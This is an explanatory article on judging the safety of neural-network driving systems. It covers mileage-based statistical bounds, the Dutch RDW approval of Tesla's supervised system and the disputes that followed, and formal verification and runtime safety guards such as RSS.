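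Judging a network by its measured driving is quite practical for fairly common failures. Showing that it makes no more than one unneeded stop per million kilometres takes three million kilometres without one, which a large fleet covers in days. But someone has to count the unneeded stops, including those a driver cut short with the accelerator.

Deaths are much rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles on American roads in 2024, or one per 83 million miles. To show a lower rate, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without killing anyone. Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner, specialists in the safety of automated vehicles, used a taxi example with one critical crash per 134 million miles, which requires about 400 million miles without one.

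If the fleet has a crash, the developer can continue, but the factor of three rises. For *k* crashes, it becomes the mean of the Poisson distribution that gives *k* or fewer crashes 5% of the time.

| Events during the test | Factor | Miles needed to beat one death per 83 million miles | Miles needed in the taxi example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 250 million | 400 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 395 million | 635 million |
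| 2 | 6.30 | 525 million | 845 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 645 million | 1,040 million |

A good network can easily fail the shortest version of this test. A network twice as safe as the target has only a 22% chance of finishing the distance without an event (e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22), and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. Developers therefore have to plan for the lower rows of the table.

The bound also assumes a constant failure rate, but a car's failure rate depends on the road, the weather and the light, so the bound holds only for the mixture of conditions in which the fleet drove. If a network brakes for bridge shadows when the sun is low, a hundred million kilometres of midday driving would not reveal it.

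### Twenty-four million kilometres in the Netherlands

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's supervised system for Dutch roads on 10 April 2026. In June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had since driven about 24 million kilometres using the system "without any relevant incidents". This puts the rate of relevant incidents below one per 8 million kilometres with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

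How much this shows depends on which crashes count as relevant, and RDW's explanation does not define the term. Tesla counted 23.6 million kilometres between 10 April and 5 June, with no motorway collisions and three crashes on smaller roads, according to EVXL's *Dutch Minister Backs RDW On Tesla FSD*. RDW evidently did not regard those three as relevant, or did not know of them. If they count, the observed rate is one crash per 7.9 million kilometres and the upper bound is one per 3 million. EVXL also emphasised a gap between Tesla's figure and the 24 million *miles* it attributed to the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans. This looks like a unit error, since RDW and Reuters' *Dutch road authority says 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands using 'self-driving' software* (2026) both give kilometres.

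Deaths on Dutch roads are far too rare for 24 million kilometres of driving to give a good estimate of the Teslas' death rate. About 675 people died in Dutch traffic in 2024, and motor vehicles cover something like 140 billion kilometres there in a year, which makes roughly one death per 200 million kilometres. At that rate, 24 million kilometres would produce an average of 0.12 deaths. If the Teslas were as dangerous as average traffic, there was an 89% chance that nobody would die, and if they were ten times as dangerous, the chance was still 30%.

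Serious injuries are around ten times as common as deaths, or about one per 20 million kilometres. The bound of one per 8 million is two and a half times that rate, so the record doesn't establish that the Teslas injure fewer people than average either. The gap is actually wider, because the average rate counts many cyclists who fell with no motor vehicle involved. The average also includes old cars, motorcycles and drunk drivers, so a new Tesla should do better than average with any software.

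Comparing death rates would take a record of about 600 million kilometres without a death. At the pace of those first weeks, the Dutch fleet would need more than four years to drive that far. Tesla could get there sooner with more cars in more countries, but a developer can only collect such distances from cars it has already sold, so the network has to be on the road before anyone can judge it by its death rate. Before the approval, RDW had data from 1.8 million kilometres, over which average traffic would cause about 0.01 deaths.

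The 24 million kilometres also date from April to June, when Dutch roads are free of ice and the nights are short, so they do not show how the system drives on ice. Regulators in the Netherlands and the Nordic countries had raised concerns about icy roads, speeding and drivers who get round the safeguards against phone use, according to emails described in ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*.

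### Distance driven with a supervisor

All of these Teslas had a driver who was supposed to be watching the road. Let *f* be the rate at which the system makes an error that would hurt someone if nobody stepped in, and let *m* be the share of those errors that the driver fails to correct. The harm that such errors cause then has the rate

harm = f × m

The fleet's record limits only the product of the network's dangerous error rate and *m*, the share of those errors that drivers fail to catch. Suppose drivers catch 99 dangerous errors in every 100, so that *m* is 0.01. A harm rate of one per 8 million kilometres would then allow one dangerous error every 80,000 kilometres. This may be acceptable in a supervised car. In a driverless taxi *m* is 1, so the same network would cause harm every 80,000 kilometres, or about once every year or two for a busy vehicle. Supervised distance therefore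 can't count as evidence for Tesla's robotaxis, even though they can run the same software as its customer cars.

*m* also changes over time, because people pay attention to a new feature and then get used to it. The Dutch fleet's 24 million kilometres come to about 600 kilometres per car, a few weeks of ordinary driving, so most of these drivers were still beginners with the system. In April, ETSC asked how RDW had assessed overreliance "over prolonged use (days, weeks, months)". It cited the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and had found on 31 March that overreliance on assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes.

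Drivers also decide where to use the system. If they switch it off in heavy rain or before a junction they don't trust it to handle, its record leaves out those difficult kilometres. Comparing that record with all human driving, which includes them, makes the system look better than it is.

More detailed data could partly separate *f* from *m*. If Tesla published every takeover, with a recording and an independent judgement of what would have happened without it, outsiders could estimate how often the network makes dangerous errors. NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) reports that, as of 1 December, RDW had still recorded no relevant incident that required it to intervene. But RDW released no figures on takeovers and no updated total for distance driven. The site rightly adds that the system may well have made errors that drivers corrected.

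### When the software changes

The formula assumes that one system drove all the kilometres, but developers keep retraining their networks. If the count restarted with each new version, no version would stay in service long enough for its record to prove anything about deaths. If the old kilometres counted in full, a new version with a dangerous new fault would inherit the clean record of earlier versions.

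One way to choose a point in between is the power prior, which the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced in 2000 for reusing data from earlier studies. The analyst gives the old data a weight *a* between 0 and 1. The likelihood of the old clean record is e^(−λ·d_old), and raising it to the power *a* gives e^(−λ·a·d_old), as if the old fleet had driven only that fraction of its distance. Multiplying by the likelihood of the new record, and treating all rates as equally plausible beforehand, gives an exponential distribution for λ. Ninety-five per cent of it lies below

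3 ÷ (d_new + a × d_old)

This is the rule of three again, but with the old version's distance given less weight. The next table assumes 24 million clean kilometres on the old version and 2 million on the new one.

| Weight given to the old version | Effective distance | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 million km | one per 0.7 million km |
| 0.25 | 8 million km | one per 2.7 million km |
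| 0.5 | 14 million km | one per 4.7 million km |
| 1 | 26 million km | one per 8.7 million km |

The result depends almost entirely on the weight, which can't be derived from the distances. An analyst should at least fix it before seeing the new version's results. Engineers could support a high weight by running both versions on the same recorded scenes and showing that they nearly always act alike. But this is weak assurance about rare failures, since the two versions might agree on 999,999 scenes in a million and differ on the one where the new version brakes under a bridge. Salay and colleagues warn that retraining can rearrange a network arbitrarily, which is a reason to keep the weight low for severe, rare events, even if a higher one is fair for routine behavior such as smooth lane keeping.

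The same question arises between continents, because RDW states that the American and European versions of Tesla's software are not comparable one to one. If so, American crash investigations do not apply directly to the European version, and Tesla cannot fully count its much larger American distances as evidence in Europe either. Tesla has tried to use its American driving, publishing a dataset from its own European and North American testing before the European decision, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*.

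For the Dutch approval, Tesla must check any significant software update with RDW beforehand, RDW's head of type approvals, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, told Sterling and Sriram of Reuters. RDW has not made public whether it then gives less weight to evidence from before the update, or how much less.

### How RDW approved the system

The Dutch approval of Tesla's FSD Supervised in April was the system's first in Europe and is the best example so far of a regulator relying heavily on measured driving. It came under UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems as "driver control assistance systems". The approval was valid only in the Netherlands at first, and other EU countries could choose whether to recognise it, according to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026).

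Tesla's network did not comply with the whole of Regulation 171. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), written by two RDW officials, gives two general reasons why end-to-end systems may fall short. Such a system "sometimes cannot practically be bound by specific limits", which the regulation prescribes. Traditional tests also suit it badly because they assume that a tester can repeat a manoeuvre and get the same result. Critics of these networks make a similar point about ISO 26262, but RDW drew a different conclusion. It waived the requirements that did not fit and asked for other evidence.

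The legal basis is Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, which allows exemptions for technology that is incompatible with existing rules. The manufacturer has to explain the incompatibility, describe how it will ensure "at least an equivalent level of safety" to the waived requirements, and present test results that prove it. Article 39 does not require evidence that the car is safer than a human driver, so an approval does not establish whether it is. Tesla was not the first to use Article 39. Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, also has an approval under it.

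In the process Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe, the manufacturer applies, and the authority then assesses its safety management system and safety concept, checks its simulation tools, tests the car on a track and validates it on public roads. A final review of the safety concept follows, and then monitoring in service. Their slides list a "Driving Behaviour Exam" and "Proving Statistical Relevance", which fit the analogy with licensing a human driver. But they also list an audit of the whole organisation, so even a regulator willing to judge the driving considers more than the driving.

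The work on FSD Supervised took more than 18 months. RDW says it carried out more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic, on many types of road and in extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system, and compared test vehicles that had FSD Supervised with the latest Tesla models that did not. This comparison is sensible because it removes the advantage that a new, well-equipped car has over average traffic. The drivers may still have differed, since people in test vehicles probably watch the road more closely than customers do.

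Driving RDW's reported 1.8 million kilometres in 3,000 hours would require an average speed of 600 kilometres an hour. Unless RDW tested for far longer than its "more than 3,000 hours" suggests, most of the distance must have been driven outside its own testing, presumably by Tesla. RDW says it checked how Tesla collected these data and had its own experts review the company's statistical analysis.

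Even if no events occurred in 1.8 million kilometres, the upper bound on the event rate would still be one per 600,000 kilometres. RDW can therefore learn something from the comparison about frequent events, such as hard braking or drifting out of lane, but almost nothing directly about serious crashes. RDW does not state in its account which events it compared or what the results were.

RDW's safety claims rest largely on the human driver. Sensors monitor whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. The system warns inattentive drivers and, if they persist, temporarily stops them from using it. In April RDW wrote that this strict monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June it had changed the wording to "at least as safe as", again citing the monitoring. In both statements it added that correct use contributes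 positively to road safety. RDW was therefore judging the network together with an attentive driver, and it would be a mistake to cite its approval as a finding about the network alone.

After the approval, RDW required monthly reports instead of the annual ones the rules require. It can investigate further or impose measures on Tesla if the data give cause for concern. This is sensible, because nobody could have measured the rate of rare crashes beforehand, and RDW has to watch for them as the cars cover more distance.

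### The dispute over Tesla's statistics

On 15 June 2026 Reuters reported that Tesla had given the Dutch and Swedish authorities safety statistics from its own publications. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted criticised the statistics, and NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reports the verdict that they amounted to misleading marketing. According to EVXL, Tesla linked to its safety report in a November 2024 letter to RDW and claimed that wider use of FSD leads to safer roads. EVXL also reports that, after the Dutch approval, a Tesla policy manager sent Swedish officials slides claiming that cars with FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver, and that the system could have prevented 32,000 deaths.

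The factor of seven is flawed for the reasons already described. The cars had drivers who could correct the system, and the comparison was with the average American driver, who drives an older car, including on roads where Tesla owners may prefer to switch FSD off.

Karremans told parliament the next day that one could question Tesla's statistics, but that RDW had not based its approval on them. He refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). RDW also denied that Tesla had misled it (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026).

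RDW told Reuters that it had not relied on data submitted by Tesla, but this is hard to reconcile with its June explanation, which refers to "the Tesla data used by the RDW". Most likely, RDW ignored the published crash statistics and used engineering data from test cars after checking that data. That would be reasonable, but only someone with access to the file could confirm this.

### ETSC's questions and the closed file

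Within a week of the approval, ETSC sent RDW nine questions in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It argued that research on assisted driving had found no convincing safety benefit beyond what compulsory features such as automatic emergency braking already provide, and asked for the evidence behind RDW's "positive contribution". RDW's statements of April and June address some of the questions more fully than others.

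| What ETSC asked | What RDW's two statements offer |
|---|---|
| Evidence of a benefit beyond compulsory safety features | The amount and kind of testing, but no results |
| How the system monitors the driver, including when the driver is holding something | Checks on eyes and on whether hands are available; nothing specific on held objects |
| How well the monitoring works, and how hands-off driving affects reaction times | No figures |
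| Whether tests took place in other EU countries | Data from 1.8 million km "in Europe", with no list of countries |
| Which parts of Regulation 171 the system meets | No list of requirements met or waived |
| How RDW monitors safety in use | Monthly reports and continuous analysis |
| How RDW dealt with US investigations into red lights and degraded cameras | The US and EU versions are not comparable |
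| Whether the system may drive at night, and whether RDW tested this | "A wide range of conditions"; no mention of night |
| How RDW assessed overreliance over weeks and months | Strict monitoring of the driver; no long-term study |

The answer about monitoring is the most satisfactory. The answer about the American investigations is the weakest, because two versions of a program can differ and still share a fault. RDW could have said whether it tested for these failures and what it found. ETSC also pointed to a video that appeared to show the system crossing a solid lane line in the Netherlands. The video makes it fair to ask about the tests, though one clip can't show how often this happens.

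Outsiders can't answer the remaining questions because RDW keeps the safety file closed. Jalopnik's *Dutch Regulators Keep FSD Data Secret On Tesla's Request* reports that RDW told Reuters that releasing the details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails that Reuters obtained under public-records law show that Tesla had pressed for secrecy since late 2024. In April 2025 Tesla asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" disclose the documents, according to Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Seeks to Keep FSD Safety Data Confidential; European Regulators Refuse* (2026).

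Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, writes that RDW sealed its review at Tesla's request. RDW replies that it judged for itself what the law protects, and that it aims to be as open as the rules on type approval permit. Both accounts may be true, and either way the review is sealed to readers who want to check the evidence.

Secrecy particularly weakens this way of showing safety, because people who accept that nobody can read the network are relying on the measurements instead. If they can't see which events RDW counted, over what distance and compared with what, they have to take the measurements on trust as well. RDW could probably publish event counts, distances and definitions without revealing how the network works. Tesla heavily redacted its American crash reports, which creates the same problem.

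ETSC points out that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB, so it is unclear who would investigate if a Tesla using the system killed someone in a country that had only recognised the Dutch approval. At an EU meeting on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse the in-service data for such countries. RDW replied that if a situation arose, it would discuss it with the national authorities. The statistics will improve only if someone adds up the kilometres and crashes for all of Europe, and RDW's reply leaves open who would do that.

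### The European decision

Three days after the approval, van Nieuwenhoven told Sterling and Sriram that a system fit for Dutch roads was fit for the rest of Europe too. Other governments have been slower to agree. The European Commission can approve the system throughout the EU only by adopting an implementing act, after the member states vote in the Technical Committee for Motor Vehicles. At least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour.

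Meanwhile, countries can recognise the Dutch approval individually. Lithuania, Estonia, Belgium and Denmark had done so by mid-June. Denmark's motoring association, FDM, however, said that its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour. By 1 December the system was authorised in the Netherlands and eleven other EU countries, the largest of which is Italy.

Objections from larger countries, including France, about speed and the monitoring of drivers led to changes. Until the autumn, drivers could set the system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reported on 3 November that RDW had approved a reduction to 10%. According to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the margin now also returns to zero whenever the car starts, drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and warnings about inattention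 come earlier. Tesla also renamed the system in Europe from Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving, which RDW says was the company's own initiative.

These changes probably make the cars safer, but the 24 million kilometres from the spring were driven with different speed settings and warnings. It is therefore unclear how much of that distance should count, even if the network stayed the same. The governments asked for and got limits on what the car and its driver may do, and none of these changes required anyone to know how the network works.

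The committee discussed the Dutch request at two meetings without voting. It then moved its December meeting from the 1st to the 7th and finally to the 15th (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). The draft agenda mentions a possible vote for the first time. Jakobi reports that the Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, and that the Commission was drafting a decision while all parties still thought further technical changes were needed.

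*France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced on 4 December that France would vote in favour. France's support matters a great deal because it has about 15% of the EU's population and most of the countries that had approved the system nationally are small. The French ministry has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads. Germany, with nearly a fifth of the EU's population, had not recognised the Dutch approval at the start of December.

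A rejection would end the existing national approvals (after six months, according to Jakobi). A vote in favour would affect more than Tesla, because Article 40 of the same EU regulation would then require the Commission to start adapting the rules that the exemption set aside. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), ETSC objects that a committee meeting behind closed doors would in effect be deciding the future of hands-off driving in European towns, and asks for a public discussion before any vote.

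## The view that the network must be bounded by separate checks

Some engineers accept that nobody can fully specify an end-to-end driving network, and that test driving takes too long to expose its rarest failures. They would leave the network unverified and put a safety guard between it and the car's controls. This separate, simpler mechanism checks each command and replaces any that breaks a stated rule. Because the guard is small, engineers can write down what it should do, test its parts and even prove that it follows its rules. They can't do this for the network, and its size is only part of the reason.

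### What formal verification proves

Formal verification of a network means proving that its output has some property for every input in a chosen set. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the condition as

∀ x ∈ X: ψ(f(x))

where f is the network, X the set of inputs and ψ the property. A test checks a single x, whereas a proof covers all of X, including inputs that nobody has recorded. In practice, the software searches for a counterexample, an input in X for which the property fails. It has a proof once it has ruled out every possible counterexample.

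A toy network with one input and two units shows how this works:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Each unit passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero, as units in many real networks do. Suppose the software must prove that f(x) stays below 1.5 whenever x lies between 0 and 2. It starts by bounding each unit separately. The left unit's output lies between 0 and 2 and the right unit's between 0 and 1, so their difference is at most 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the claim. The software then splits the inputs at x = 1, where the right unit switches on. Below 1 the output equals x, and above 1 it is exactly 1, so it never exceeds 1, which proves the claim. Every unit that might switch can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good tools avoid most of these cases by tightening the bounds, but they still run out of time on some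 problems.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that researchers now set for neural network verification tools.

| Network | Weights | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice it gives |
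| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label of a tiny photograph survives a change of 1/255 in every colour value |
| Traffic-sign recognisers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The sign's label survives small changes to the image |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to one pixel, several or all of them |

The tools attempt these proofs within a time limit and often fail. Even the largest network in the competition has only about one seventieth of the number of weights Elluswamy gave for FSD v15. Transformers, the type of network behind most large AI models, are particularly hard to verify. The team that supplied the two transformers in the table cut them to two or three layers, and these networks label only about 60% of unaltered photographs correctly.

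Another set of problems uses networks that researchers trained to make proofs easier. One of these networks labels 83.5% of its test photographs correctly. The leading tool could prove for only 66% of the photographs that the network keeps the correct label when every colour value changes by 2/255. The tool left 6.6% of the cases undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

A proof of this kind would also be weak evidence of safety. The corresponding property for a driving network is that its steering and acceleration hardly change when the pixels hardly change. A network that brakes for a bridge's shadow could have this property, since it would brake just as reliably for a slightly different shadow.

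### Why pixels cannot express "do not hit a pedestrian"

ACAS Xu takes in five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, so engineers can write rules directly about its inputs. A camera network takes in millions of colour values, and a rule about pedestrians would have to state which combinations of values show a pedestrian. *CAMUS* (2019) explains that every possible grid of colour values is technically an image, but few of them make sense and nobody can describe which ones. Salay and Czarnecki considered defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head, but each of these is as hard to define in pixels as a whole pedestrian.

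*Generate and Verify* (2020) reaches the same conclusion about most of the properties that people want from a perception network, and both papers propose a way round it. Engineers take an image generator g, which turns a description s of a scene into a picture, and verify the generator and the network together:

∀ s ∈ S: ψ(s, f(g(s)))

The rule can now include a pedestrian three metres ahead, because s contains that position. One problem in the 2026 competition uses this approach. A generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. The tools then try to prove that a second network estimates nearly the same distance from the image.

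The proof covers only images the generator can produce. If it never produces an image of low sun under a bridge, the proof does not apply to that scene. Someone must also show that the generated pedestrians resemble real ones. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that a perfect model exists for any real-world task, because failures are too easy to find. They recommend statistical guarantees instead, which bring back the problem of measuring rare events.

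### A complex driver and a simple checker

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses the established names for the alternative: doer, checker and fallback. The doer, here the network, proposes a command. The checker decides whether to allow it, and the fallback supplies another command if the checker refuses. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rule in one line:

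u = u_network if u_network ∈ A, otherwise u = u_safe

A is the set of allowed commands at that moment. To rely on this rule, a developer has to show that A contains only safe commands, that u_safe is safe whenever the car needs it, and that the checker computes A from correct information about the road. None of this involves the network's weights, so engineers can concentrate the rigour of ASIL D on a fairly short program. They can also retrain the network without invalidating the evidence for the guard, provided that the guard takes no information from the network. This is an advantage because Salay and colleagues had argued that retraining can undo much of an ordinary safety assessment.

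### A safe following distance

The best-known set of rules for such a checker is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) as an alternative to proving safety by test mileage. They calculated that showing a car to be a thousand times safer than a human driver would take some 30 billion miles.

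Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) puts five common-sense rules into mathematical form. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It should take care where it can't see far, and avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

For the rule about hitting a car from behind, RSS assumes a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows for. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may even be accelerating, and then brakes less hard. The smallest safe gap is the rear car's total stopping distance minus the front car's:

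d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² ÷ (2 b_r) − v_f² ÷ (2 b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration while it reacts, b_r is its minimum deceleration when it then brakes, and b_f is the front car's maximum deceleration. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one.

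d = 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + 21² ÷ 8 − 20² ÷ 16
 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

This is about two seconds of driving, close to the gap learner drivers are taught to keep. If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more after half a second, as the formula assumes, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't brake harder than b_f or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a formal proof of the same rule, derived from both cars' equations of motion.

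The distance depends heavily on the assumed values.

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The rear car can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| The response time is 1.5 seconds | 73.4 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 65.4 m |

With cautious values, the car leaves gaps that other drivers fill, and it may have to brake again each time. The proof still holds if the values are bold, but conditions on the road may violate its assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, which makes sense because the choice determines how much risk to accept for smoother traffic. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that the required responses may be quite harsh even with good values.

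### A guard tested on a trained network

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (August 2026), Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues tested a guard of this kind by attaching it to TransFuser v6, a research network that drives from camera, lidar and radar data. They left the network's weights unchanged. "Neuro-symbolic" means that a neural network and explicit rules work together.

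The guard works in three steps, called read, reason and restrict. It reads detected objects, a labelled overhead map of the surroundings, radar returns and the network's planned path. Five rules then turn this information into limits on the controls. Four limit the throttle and brake in response to obstacles, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians, and the fifth limits steering at high speed so that the tyres keep their grip.

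Most of the rules compare the car's speed with the highest speed from which it could still stop in the available distance *d*, which is √(2*bd*) for a braking rate *b*. For example, with 18 metres to a red light and braking of 4 m/s², that speed is 12 m/s, so a car doing 15 m/s gets a limit that forces it to brake. The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance based on RSS and considers only objects close to the network's planned path, so a car parked at the kerb does not trigger it.

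The last step picks the allowed command closest to what the network proposed. If u runs from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle), this amounts to

u = min(u_network, g_obstacle, g_speed, g_red, g_pedestrian)

where each g is the limit from one rule. If the network's command is below all four limits, it passes unchanged. Otherwise a log can show which rule replaced it.

The main test was Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and the other uses unfamiliar ones. The guarded network drove each route three times. The researchers also ran Bench2Drive, a more conventional test. In the table, "clean" means the car completed the route without failing it. The Driving Score rewards progress and deducts points for infractions.

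| Result | Network alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar routes, clean | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Unfamiliar routes, Driving Score | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Familiar routes, clean | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Familiar routes, Driving Score | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Bench2Drive, clean | 99.0% | 94.8% |
| Bench2Drive, Driving Score | 94.5 | 89 |
| Runs with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Runs with a collision with fixed objects | 15.0% | 7.7% |
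| Runs with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Runs with a penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard helped most in situations the network handled poorly. In one scene the network accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard stopped the car because the radar detected something solid. The 15% gain in success reported in the abstract is relative, from 70.7% to 81.3%. The guard preserved the Driving Score, as the abstract claims, only on the unfamiliar routes, and it made the driving worse where the network already drove well.

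The collision rates are based on few events. They are consistent with 300 runs, in which case the pedestrian rates of 6.3% and 3.0% would be 19 and 9 collisions, and the vehicle rates of 4.7% and 3.3% would be 14 and 10. The difference in vehicle collisions could easily be due to chance. The Fail2Drive figures for the network alone also come from a public leaderboard, so small differences between the two set-ups may have affected the comparison.

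Patiño Idarraga and colleagues say the Driving Score stayed flat because it penalises stalled cars as well as crashes. Their complaint is fair for a car that waits too long at a crossing in an empty simulated town, but on a motorway a car that stops too readily can cause a crash.

### Developers that run such a layer

The Mercedes-Benz CLA is the clearest example of this approach in a car on sale. It runs a learned system alongside a second system that acts as a guardrail, which NVIDIA calls a "parallel classical safety stack". Neither this description nor NVIDIA's product page lists the guardrail's rules or shows how often it overrides the learned system.

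Waymo describes the layer that checks its robotaxis' planned paths as rigorous but does not say whether it consists of written rules. The component that generates the path also produces signals for validating it, so the check may not be fully independent of that component.

Mobileye builds RSS into its driving software because, it argues, a network does not need to learn basic safety principles. But Mobileye rejects a pure end-to-end design, so its products don't show how RSS performs around one. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), who directs onboard autonomy at General Motors, describes the company's strategy of using "guardrails" to limit the planned path according to physics, drivable space and safety margins, but names no car that uses them. Agarwal also argues that an end-to-end network with guardrails around it is still hard to inspect and validate, so GM also wants readable outputs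 inside the system.

### What the guard can see

The RSS proof takes the positions and speeds of other cars as given. If the guard's input omits a stationary lorry, its calculation will be correct for that input, but it will let the car drive into the lorry. Any guard therefore needs trustworthy perception, and perception today mostly relies on another neural network. Critics can reasonably object that the guard moves the unverifiable part into perception instead of removing it.

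The objection is strongest when the guard relies on the driving network's own outputs. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues took most of their guard's information from TransFuser v6, so the guard could also miss an object that the network missed. Radar covered part of this gap, but a car with only cameras lacks this second source.

Mobileye's reply is redundancy. Mobileye builds one perception system from cameras alone and another from lidar and radar. For decisions with more than two possible answers, such as where the lane runs, Mobileye combines three systems. A Primary proposes an answer, a Guardian judges whether it is valid, and if the Guardian rejects it, the car follows a Fallback with an answer of its own. Suppose each system errs with probability ε, independently of the others. The car gets a wrong answer if the Primary errs and the Guardian misses it, if the Primary errs and the Fallback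 errs too, or if the Guardian rejects a good answer and the Fallback errs:

ε² + ε²(1 − ε) + ε²(1 − ε) ≈ 3ε²

If each system errs once in 1,000 cases, the combination errs about three times in a million. This agrees with the theorem on Mobileye's slides that the combined error rate shrinks with the square of each system's error rate.

The theorem assumes that the Primary and the Guardian fail independently, which is hard to establish. If a shared cause such as heavy spray makes the Guardian fail during 1% of the Primary's errors, those joint failures alone occur ten times in a million. Separate sensors make shared failures less likely, but a developer would still have to measure how often they happen, which takes a great deal of driving because they are rare. Still, testing whether two systems detect the same lorry is much easier than testing whether a network drives well, because recordings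 can supply the right answer.

### False alarms

A guard can also cause the hazard. In the running example, the modular car's detector reported a stationary lorry 100 metres ahead when there was only a shadow. At 30 m/s, with the other values as before, RSS requires a gap of 135 metres to a stationary object. A guard that received this report would brake the car even if the network had correctly decided to drive on.

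Guards check commands many times a second, so they need very low error rates. A guard that makes ten independent checks a second and wrongly intervenes in one of every million would do so about every 28 hours, or every 3,000 kilometres at motorway speed. To meet the example target of one undesired event per million kilometres, it could wrongly intervene at most once in about 330 million checks.

Adding sensors does not help if each can trigger the brakes on its own. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports Shashua's point that letting any one of three sensors trigger the brakes triples unnecessary braking. Requiring two of the three to agree makes false alarms much rarer, but the car then fails to brake for a real obstacle that only one sensor has detected. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues instead reduced false alarms by ignoring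 objects away from the planned path and by restricting the car only gently when the guard's detection of a red light was uncertain. Their guard still made the car slower on familiar routes.

False alarms are hard to count because, once the guard has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The log of a prevented crash may look the same as the log of a needless stop. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes one remedy, in which researchers record simulated drives without the guard and then replay them with the guard switched on. This shows whether each intervention came before an accident in the original drive.

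### When the network itself brakes

This kind of guard does not prevent unneeded stops. Every rule in the formula of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues sets an upper limit on u, and full braking is below any such limit, so the guard lets the network brake to a standstill for a shadow. The rule about following distance does not forbid the stop either, because it makes the car behind responsible for keeping its distance.

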